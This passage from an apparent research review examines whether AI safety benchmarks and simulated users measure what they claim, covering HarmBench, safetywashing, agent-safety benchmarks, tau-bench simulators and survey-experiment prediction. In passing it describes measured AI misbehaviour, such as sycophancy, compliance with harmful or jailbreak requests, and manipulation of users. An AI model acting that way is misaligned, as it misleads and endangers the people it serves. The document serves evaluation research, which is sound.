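Four of the ten categories pass, but three of those pass by less than 0.01, and three other categories fail by less than 0.03. These margins are too small to mean much. With 13 models, a single correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.95, and averaging over pairs of benchmarks reduces this uncertainty only somewhat because the same models appear in every pair. The test is also hard to pass because rankings within one benchmark share a judge and a style of prompt, which raises the discriminant correlations.

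The last three rows, by contrast, have gaps of 0.33 to 0.40. A model that looks safe on privacy in one benchmark may look unsafe in another, even though both benchmarks take their categories from provider policies. Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe the whole analysis as exploratory. They matched categories by label, so the "privacy" prompts in two benchmarks may test different things.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same reasoning on a larger scale, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capability. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as refusal, bias or reasoning, and excluded four that barely distinguished between models and four whose answer format distorted the scores. Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks for the same concept ranked models consistently. For refusal, bias and the detection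 of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks for the same concept varied widely and were often close to zero or negative.

They checked this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that uses the pattern of passes and failures to estimate each AI model's level on a hidden trait and each item's difficulty. For every pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions from one shared trait with predictions from two separate traits. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. For pairs with the same concept, separate traits improved accuracy by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. Both improvements are small, but the safety benchmarks had less in common.

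Benchmarks with a similar design often agreed more than benchmarks with a similar subject. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias within one benchmark were closer than rankings for gender bias in two different benchmarks. Desai and colleagues then tested what predicted a high correlation between pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. Sharing one of three scoring formats had about twice the effect of sharing a concept. When they divided the formats into LLM judges and everything else, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. But format and concept are hard to separate here, because researchers tend to score refusal with a judge and reasoning with an answer key.

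They also tested whether individual benchmarks fit their labels. In one item from BBQ, which is supposed to measure social bias, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so an improvement in reasoning could be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

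Desai and colleagues stress that weak agreement between the benchmarks does not prove they are badly made. A test of refusing weapons requests and a test of refusing to write insults could both be valid and still rank models differently. But weak agreement is evidence against reporting a result on one benchmark as the model's general level of "refusal".

### When no single attribute lies behind a score

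HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages five datasets into one number. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) identifies four of the five as plausible measures of the same attribute, a model's tendency to decline dangerous requests. On three of those four, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, so these datasets no longer separated current models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis that found high or very high levels of this problem, called saturation, in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

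That left HarmBench, where the pass rate was 67%. Stewart and colleagues analysed the results of 81 models on 398 of its items. In the basic form of their statistical model, the chance that model i passes item j is

P = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's tendency to refuse, bⱼ is the difficulty of the item, aⱼ is how sharply the item separates models, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If one attribute produced the results, one θ per model should be enough to predict them. The alternative gave each model three values of θ, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

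The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted both versions to the rest and predicted the hidden results. The average error (log-loss) was 0.322 for the best version with one attribute and 0.258 for the version with three, so the typical probability assigned to the actual results rose from about 72% to 77%. Direct and embedded requests were closely related (a correlation of 0.79), but copyright was less closely related to either (0.45 and 0.60). Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, which has little to do with detecting danger.

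Most of the evidence against a single attribute comes from the copyright items. Without them, separating direct from embedded requests still improved the predictions in all five random splits of the data, but only from about 75% to 76%, a difference that would rarely change a decision.

Their other test compared models from different developers. If one attribute explains the results, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass any item. This did not hold for 13 of the 398 items. When the researchers matched models separately for each of the three kinds of request, only one such item remained. The apparent differences between developers may therefore have come from treating the three kinds of request as one. The evidence is limited because the test included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and matching within each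 kind of request could also hide real differences between the companies. The results also depend on HELM's LLM judges and a strict pass mark, and HarmBench's original classifier might have produced a different pattern.

Two models can get the same HarmBench score even when one complies with four times as many dangerous requests as the other. About 100 of the benchmark's 400 items concern copyright. A model that passes 39 of the copyright items and 285 of the other 300 scores 81%, and so does a model that passes 84 of the copyright items and 240 of the others. The first model complies with 15 of the dangerous requests and the second with 60.

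Borsboom and colleagues argue that a test cannot be valid for an attribute that does not exist. By that standard, the HarmBench score does not measure harmful refusal. But a score does not have to measure one underlying attribute to be useful. Desai and colleagues cite the Apgar score, which doctors use to summarise a newborn's condition by adding up five signs that need not correlate. Harm to users is arguably a similar sum. Advice on weapons, help with fraud and encouragement of delusions all add to expected harm, and a model that does one of these need not do the others.

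A benchmark therefore does not have to measure a single attribute to be used as an index of harm, but somebody has to justify the weights. An index of expected harm would weight each kind of reply by how often it occurs and how much damage it does. Copyright makes up a quarter of the HarmBench score only because it makes up a quarter of the items. Stewart and colleagues recommend keeping the behaviours separate, which leaves decision-makers to choose the weights.

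### Safety scores and general capability

General capability might be a common factor behind many safety scores. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that varies most across models. They then correlated the models' ranks on that score with their ranks on various safety benchmarks.

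Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and 0.79 for MT-Bench, which tests how well replies match human preferences. A company could raise its scores on all three by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

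The pattern did not hold for the tests that most resemble a static harm benchmark. On HarmBench, more capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. More capable models were also more sycophantic (−0.67), and most bias measures were only weakly related to capability. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. A safety score can also correlate with capability and still be accurate, since a model that knows more medicine may well give fewer dangerous answers. Ren and colleagues mainly asked whether safety research adds anything to what larger models would achieve anyway.

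Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined the same question for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads 571 stored records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main result is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe).

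About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 score is

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

This beat five of the 21 models with usable results. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, even though they could all partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, would give the same program 0.5, no better than guessing.

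R-Judge's correlation with capability also depends on the metric. The correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.76 for F1 but only 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe, even though both metrics were calculated from the same verdicts.

AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out multi-step harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues compared it with a separate test that combined forbidden prompts from StrongREJECT with three jailbreak templates. To control for capability, they removed the part of each ranking that scores on MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) could predict, then correlated what was left. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled by developer. AgentHarm scores therefore seem to contain information about harmful compliance that knowledge alone does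 not explain.

This is evidence of convergent validity, but it has weaknesses. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and both use OpenAI models as graders. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks skill. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, so controlling for them may not account for differences in skill with tools. The safest model on AgentHarm was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge. Its high safety score might reflect caution, lack of skill or both.

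The study also shows that results from a small sample of models can easily mislead. Among seven models, those better at recognising safe records on R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models there was almost no correlation (+0.02). When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

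Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ranked 12 models on four agent benchmarks and found no more agreement than random orderings would give (Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.10, with p = 0.94). This disagreement is not surprising in itself, because the benchmarks cover different risks. A model might ignore malicious instructions hidden in a web page and still help a user who openly asks for something harmful. A developer would be wrong to treat one of these scores as a substitute for another, or any of them as a measure of agent safety as a whole.

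### Where the benchmarks agree

Given the audits' results, static benchmarks still have some uses. In the crossed design, Gemma-2 was among the three safest of the 13 models in every combination the researchers compared, and two of the three abliterated models were always among the four least safe. A developer could therefore use almost any of these benchmarks to detect a model that had lost its safeguards. Saturated datasets can work too, because a model that failed many items nearly every other model passes would stand out.

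The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a model deliberately altered to stop refusing is easy to identify. Developers more often choose between similar models, whose rankings depended much more on the benchmark. One model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions depending on the combination of prompts and scorer. A developer could make such a model look fairly safe or fairly unsafe just by choosing the benchmark.

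Benchmarks also agreed better about concrete harms. For fraud, adult content, physical harm, economic harm, illegal activity and malware, the convergent correlations were between 0.78 and 0.85. If model A helps with fraud more readily than model B on one benchmark, it will usually do so on another. Harm involving privacy, political campaigning or hate depends more on who is asking and why, and a scorer has to decide whether an explanation counts as help. Human raters also find contextual harms harder to judge, as the disagreements over pity and erasure in *DisaBench* showed. Encouraging a delusion was not one of the ten categories, but it depends heavily on context, so there is little reason to expect benchmarks to agree about it as well as they did about fraud.

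Desai and colleagues found more evidence for the benchmarks' validity. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on over-refusal tests, as one would expect if scores on both depend on how cautious a model is. This pattern gives developers a reason to report the two scores together.

How much these faults matter also depends on how much people rely on published benchmarks. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), industry benchmark developers said that safety evaluations inform important decisions at their companies, but the evaluations they described did not include published benchmarks. The faults in public benchmarks may therefore influence releases less than the audits suggest. But companies' private tests could have the same problems, and outsiders cannot run the same checks on them.

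### Scores compared with scores

All these audits compare benchmark scores with other scores rather than with harm to people. Five benchmarks could agree perfectly because they all give higher scores to models that avoid alarming language, even if that language rarely hurts anyone. A benchmark that disagreed with the other four might be the only one that predicted injuries. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that none of their outside measures estimates harm in deployment. Yu and colleagues argue more generally that benchmark scores will not track real harm unless someone calibrates them against outcomes in the field.

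As a first step, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, they use refusal rates of 80.6% for violence and extremism and 84.8% for sexual content, and estimate that requests in these categories make up 0.79% and 5.93% of real queries. By their formula, the model would comply with violent or extremist requests in about 0.15% of all queries and with sexual requests in about 0.90%. (Their published table gives different results for these two categories, which do not follow from the formula.) Sexual content would therefore produce about six times as many failures despite its higher refusal rate, assuming that real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's.

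The calculation estimates how often people encounter bad replies, but not how those replies affect them. Yu and colleagues faced this limit in their benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. For scenarios involving suicide attempts, they estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, even though 12.5% of each model's replies fell below the required standard. The difference came mostly from the assumption that 59% of these teenagers used ChatGPT and 3% used Claude. They describe the result as possible exposure to harm, not clinical harm, because they did not know what happened to any teenager who received such a reply.

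## Simulated and real users compared in conversation

Simulated users can stand in for people only if they react as people do. Researchers can check this by giving people and simulated users the same tasks with the same AI system. They can also stop a real conversation just before the person's next message and have a simulator write it. Several groups made such comparisons in 2026, mostly with shopping, travel bookings and everyday chats.

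### Customer-service tasks

In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an AI agent looks up and changes records to carry out a user's requests, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. A language model normally plays the user, following written instructions, and a program checks the final state of the database. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated user with 451 people in the United States, three for each of the 165 tasks, and then had 31 simulators play the same users. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

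To summarise the differences, they introduced the User-Sim Index (USI), the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × (1 − MAE)) / 6.

D1 to D4 compare behaviour: communication style, how users give out information, how they ask for and give clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each score averages the similarity of several features, such as the share of polite messages. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its similarity is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H). GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of about 48.

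The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between the simulator's ratings of the agent and people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows three of the simulators. The row for people compares groups of participants with each other.

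| User | D1 style | D2 information | D3 clarification | D4 reactions | ECE | Ratings, 100 × (1 − MAE) | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 0.140 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 0.081 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

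DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest score of any simulator. More capable models were not generally better at playing users, except within the GPT family. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

The index combines surface realism with success rates, and a simulator can be good at one and bad at the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's messages were very little like a customer's, but the agent's success rates with it were as close to the human results as one participant group's were to another's. A developer who only wanted to know the agent's success rate would therefore do better with this simulator than with DeepSeek-V3.1. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately for this reason.

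Most simulators made the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. People complained more and wrote shorter messages. About 29% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the user. One person returning an air purifier typed a name and postcode, then said "I am not sure" when asked which order it was, and took eight turns to finish. On the same task, GPT-4o wrote full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns.

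Simulators also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a scale with only three options, and its overall performance higher by 18% of the scale. However, GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had been completed.

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Across 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did and showed no more emotion. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

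The human baseline is imperfect because the participants were also playing a role. They had no refund at stake, and an LLM judge removed conversations in which they seemed to follow their instructions poorly. Real customers may be less patient and less clear than these participants, in which case the simulators differ even more from real customers than from the participants.

### Hard tasks and overall success

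*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used retail tasks from the same benchmark with GPT-4o as the agent. When only the model simulating the user changed, the agent's success rate on 115 tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two developers could therefore report success rates about 9 percentage points apart for the same agent.

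Seshadri and colleagues first ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user. For the comparison with people, they chose 18 tasks, three at each level of difficulty from no successes in five runs to five, which set the simulated success rate at 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. On the hardest tasks, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and never with simulated users. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people and 60% with simulated users. They conclude that simulation understates success on hard tasks and overstates it on moderately difficult ones.

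This conflicts less than it may seem with the inflation that Zhou and colleagues found, because simulation overstated success overall in both studies. Seshadri and colleagues also gave hard tasks as much weight as easy ones, although the agent succeeded in about two-thirds of all the retail tasks when a simulator played the user. Zhou and colleagues report an average over the whole benchmark, where the hardest tasks count for less, so it could easily hide understated success on those tasks.

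Part of the understatement probably also comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the hard tasks. They picked tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, then compared the results with real users to those same runs. An agent with a true success rate of 31% on a task with simulated users would still fail five times in a row about 16% of the time, so such a task could end up in the hardest group. New simulated runs of the same tasks would probably have produced some successes. This selection effect does not easily explain the 21-point gap on the moderately difficult tasks, because their simulated success rate of 60% was already close to the average.

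Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by estimating difficulty from all their simulators together. However, their calibration error ignores the direction of each gap, so it cannot show whether simulation understated success on their hard tasks. The studies also used different agents and participants. Seshadri and colleagues examined failed conversations and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. Zhou and colleagues may have removed some failures caused by users when they filtered out participants who followed instructions badly. Neither design can separate these explanations.

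### Dialect and country

Simulated users also represented some groups better than others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second, and the calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Among people aged 55 or over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, but only 22 AAVE speakers were that old. Race and dialect always went together in the sample, so the study cannot show how much of the gap is due to language.

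Participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34. The calibration error was 18.9 points for both Indians and young speakers of African American English, 17.6 for Nigerians, 15.6 for Kenyans and 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English. These differences are uncertain. Each group had about 40 people who did four tasks each, which gives about 27 conversations per level of difficulty. With so few, even a perfect simulator would have an error of about 5 points by chance. The difference between the two American groups across all ages is more reliable because it is based on more people.

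Adjusting the prompt reduced the simulator's error for some groups and increased it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English and 6.2 for Indians but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a local name and city reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points and increased it for Kenyans by 8.6. An evaluator without human data from each group would not know which prompt to use.

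### Pushback and the stance gap

These comparisons mostly concern level fidelity, or how often simulated users do something. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested effect fidelity, or whether simulated users change as people do when the assistant's behaviour changes. Huang took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT chats, in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's. Simulators read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. An LLM judge then decided whether each real or simulated message pushed back by doubting or rejecting what the assistant had said, or by insisting on the user's position.

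Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of both. Huang's stance gap, D, is the simulator's change minus the real users' change:

D = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points,

with a 95% interval from −17 to −8. A constant error in how often a simulator pushes back cancels out of D.

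| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Stance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +8 |

Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back about twice as often as people did, but its rate changed by roughly the same amount as theirs, so its effect fidelity was much better than its level fidelity. The Claude models wrote replies for only about 200 conversations. Huang calculated each gap from the real replies to the same conversations, so the real rates differ slightly between rows.

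Luna's pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When a second set of LLM labels marked the assistant's position as correct, Luna pushed back after 21% of challenges and 16% of endorsements. When the labels marked it as incorrect, the rates were 49% and 58%. Real users' rates differed by only about five points between correct and incorrect positions, for both challenges and endorsements. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, writing as that user, explained why it was wrong.

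This is a problem for tests of sycophancy in which a simulated user disputes the model's answers. If the simulated user objects mostly when the model is wrong, a model that gives in is usually right to do so. The test would then measure whether the model accepts valid corrections, and give little evidence of whether it abandons a correct answer under social pressure. An evaluator can avoid this by scripting the objections, but the simulated user then no longer reacts freely.

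Huang tried two fixes. Showing Luna real replies from similar conversations brought its rate of pushback closer to people's but did not change how it responded to the assistant's stance. The second fix told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. This produced a 12-point difference between its responses to challenges and endorsements, compared with 10 points for real users in that sample. But Luna still disputed about half of the challenges labelled incorrect, although it should have judged them only by the user's beliefs. It may also have reacted to agreement only because the prompt told it to.

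These results all depend on labels from language models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the assistant's stance, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the simulators, labelled the replies. No person labelled replies under Huang's definitions. The judge found only about 45% of the cases in a public dataset of disagreements. If it missed the same share everywhere, the true stance gap would be larger, because the difference for real users would grow while Luna's stayed at zero. But the share it missed may vary. After challenges, 21% of Luna's messages claimed that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), and about half of these were insistence in other words. Counting that half as pushback reduces the gap to about 5 points. Another judge, tested on 100 conversations, gave a gap of +2. The evidence for Luna's fact-checking is stronger than for any exact value of the stance gap, because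 the fact-checking pattern also appeared with different labels for correctness.

### Overall rankings and individual judgements

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 530 people from 52 countries with simulated twins. Each person talked with four AI models and ranked them: a standard model, one given a description of the person, and two fine-tuned on human preferences. GPT-4o simulated each twin using the person's demographic details, values and wishes for how AI should behave. The twins then had their own conversations with the same four models and ranked them.

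The twins ranked the models in the same overall order as people did, and their estimates of the models' strengths correlated with people's at 0.98, although this is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be with more than four models. The twins picked their own person's favourite in 32.3% of cases, compared with 25% by guessing. In an easier version, where the twins read the person's actual conversations, they picked it in 40.1% of cases. People's own numerical ratings matched their top choice 68.8% of the time, but this is a demanding standard for the twins because each person gave both answers in one sitting.

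The twins' overall ranking could be right even though their individual judgements were poor, because many of the errors cancelled out. The twins ranked the first model in the list best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time, while people slightly preferred the last position. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so this bias did not favour any model. If a developer always listed the models in the same order, the twins' rankings would mostly reflect that order. People and twins also both preferred longer replies, and the fine-tuned models wrote longer ones, which may explain part of the agreement.

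*SimulatorArena* (2025) also supports using simulated users for comparisons of this kind. In 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing, ratings given by simulators with detailed user profiles had a correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings.

In PRISM-X, conversations with the twins developed differently from those with people. An LLM rated users' sycophancy, such as excessive praise of the assistant, on a scale from 1 to 10. The twins averaged 3.4 and people averaged 1.2. In human conversations, when either the user or the model became more sycophantic, the other's next message tended to be more sycophantic too, so flattery could build up on both sides. When a twin became more sycophantic, the model's next reply tended to be less so. The effects were small, and GPT-4o, which simulated the twins, is an old model, but a test with these twins could miss a harm that develops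 when user and model reinforce each other's behavior.

### Customers who never leave

Simulated users also seldom end a conversation for the reasons people do. In τ-bench, the simulated customer stops once it has achieved its goal. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied real customers who could lose interest, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents on a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these, 793 led to a payment. For 374 conversations, a Claude-based simulator received the parent's profile and the conversation so far and wrote the next message. A language model then rated each real and simulated message from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

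Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Only 21.9% of the real messages seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked about the price. On average, simulated messages were 0.40 steps closer to buying than real ones for parents who did not pay, and 0.09 steps closer for those who did.

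Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This almost eliminated the overall bias, but simulated messages were now 0.19 steps too resistant for buyers and still 0.10 steps too keen for non-buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction moved the error without removing it.

This conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show a similar pattern. Two parents might have identical profiles and conversations so far, when one is about to write "busy" and leave and the other is about to ask the price and pay. A simulator has no information that distinguishes them, so at best it will write each message half the time. It will look too keen for the parent who leaves and too resistant for the one who pays. The result with the new instruction may therefore be close to what an accurate simulator would produce.

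Reactions to sales pitches are better evidence of a problem. After a neutral question, 3.5% of real replies and 4.7% of simulated ones seemed to come from a customer considering a purchase. After a sales pitch, the figures were 45.3% and 75.2%. A pitch therefore appeared to raise this share by about 70 percentage points with simulated customers and 42 with real ones. Chen reports this comparison only for the original simulator, so allowing simulated customers to lose interest might have reduced the gap. Without that change, a company that trained its agent against these customers would reward pressure too much.

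### More lifelike simulators

Training on real messages can make simulated users more realistic. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared seven simulators with 1,000 real chats in 16 areas, including general and mental health. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The six prompted simulators averaged between 309 and 2,102 words, gave much more praise and revealed more about their supposed lives. UserLM, a model trained on real user messages, averaged 90 words and came closest to people's mix of requests and feedback, but it had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from the collection it was trained on. A simulator that works in one setting may also fail in another. In the customer-service tasks, UserLM had one of the lower scores on the User-Sim Index, partly because it had trouble following complex instructions.

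Realistic style is also weak evidence that a simulated user will behave realistically. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a study of people who learned the board game Othello with an AI assistant. The researchers gave simulated learners examples of human messages, which raised the similarity between their style and people's from 0.88 to 0.97. The simulated learners still named exact board positions more often than people did, and their conversations diverged from the real ones. The researchers went back to replaying real messages.

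LLM judges can give higher realism scores for the wrong behaviour. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an LLM judge scored simulated users at 0.85 and a set of reference dialogues at 0.77, partly because the simulated users were more cooperative and wrote more. A stronger test is to change the assistant and see whether simulated users respond as people do. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations with a good shopping assistant and a deliberately bad one. Simulators built from human data adapted more realistically to an assistant they had not seen than a prompt-based simulator did, though none matched people.

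### Does the gap carry over to harm?

These studies measured completed orders, opinions of AI models, the next message in a chat and payments, but not harm. The customer-service results may not apply to a simulated patient instructed to sound hopeless, because it may be less cheerful than a simulated customer who wants a refund.

Realism arguably matters less in a safety test, because an evaluator looking for a process harm, such as manipulation, mainly needs a user who draws out the bad reply. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses simulated users to test how AI affects people. Adding typing errors to those users' messages changed the rate of failures found by −1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to 1.4. The lack of typing errors, at least, seems to have made little difference.

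Many harms depend on behaviour that simulators reproduce badly. Someone who has taken a double dose of medicine and gets a refusal may close the app and do nothing. A persistent simulated user would rephrase the question and perhaps get good advice, and the evaluator would count the conversation as a success. Similarly, a confused person who describes symptoms in fragments and forgets to mention another medicine may receive dangerous advice, while a simulated user who lists everything in the first message receives safe advice from the same model.

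The errors can also make a model look more harmful than it is. A simulated user who never loses interest will stay through 20 turns of emotional pressure that would make most people leave. But a simulator like Luna would tend to correct a false belief when the assistant endorses it, while a real user would usually keep the belief and might become more certain. Because the errors run in both directions, evaluators cannot correct a simulated harm rate by reducing it by a fixed percentage.

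Simulated users also vary too little. In PRISM-X, people's conversations differed from each other most when the topic was emotional wellbeing, but the simulated twins' conversations on that topic were very similar. If a model harms a rare kind of user, a thousand similar simulated users may not include anyone like that person. Simulations may also leave out whole groups, because they represent speakers of some dialects poorly.

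The case for transfer is stronger for outcome harms, which depend on how users react. Even for process harms, the user's messages influence the model's replies, and in PRISM-X the same models were more sycophantic with twins than with people. A transcript in which a model manipulates a simulated user still shows that the model can do it. A low rate of bad replies is much weaker evidence of safety, because the people who would have received bad replies may be those who are terse, confused, angry or about to leave.

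## Whether simulated experiments recover real effects

Evidence that an AI harms people depends more on effect fidelity than on level fidelity, because a claim of harm is about the difference between how people fare with the AI and how they would have fared without it or with another version. Researchers call this difference a treatment effect and usually estimate it with a randomised experiment. They assign people to conditions by chance, measure the outcome in each group and subtract one average from the other. In a simulated experiment, a language model plays all the participants. The researcher shows each persona the treatment or the control material, asks the outcome question and compares the group averages in the same way.

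Simulated experiments are attractive for research on harm because they put no participants at risk. Researchers can check their accuracy when someone has already run the same experiment on people.

### Predicting survey experiments

The most encouraging evidence comes from survey research. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 preregistered experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated how such samples would respond in each condition. Across 476 effects, the simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.85, and GPT-4's predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

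*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a later version of this work published in *Nature*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations remained high for experiments whose results nobody had posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended, so those correlations can't be explained by the results being in the training data. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology.

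Simulated effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be too large. If three messages change people's opinions by 1, 3 and 5 points and a simulation predicts 2, 6 and 10, the correlation is perfect, but every effect is twice its real size. A developer could use such results to correctly identify the most harmful of three chatbots and still badly overestimate how much harm it does.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many interventions. The correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The megastudies are arguably the better guide for AI developers, who usually want to compare several versions of one product on one outcome. In an archive of 70 unrelated experiments, a model can get a high correlation partly by identifying which kinds of experiment tend to produce large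 effects, but that doesn't help developers choose between two similar chatbots.

Simulations also do worse on effects that differ between groups, which statisticians call interactions. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions. If a chatbot harmed people with a history of psychosis more than other users, that would be an interaction. GPT-4 also produced statistically significant effects in some cases where the original researchers had found none, so a harm that appears in a simulation may not occur in real users.

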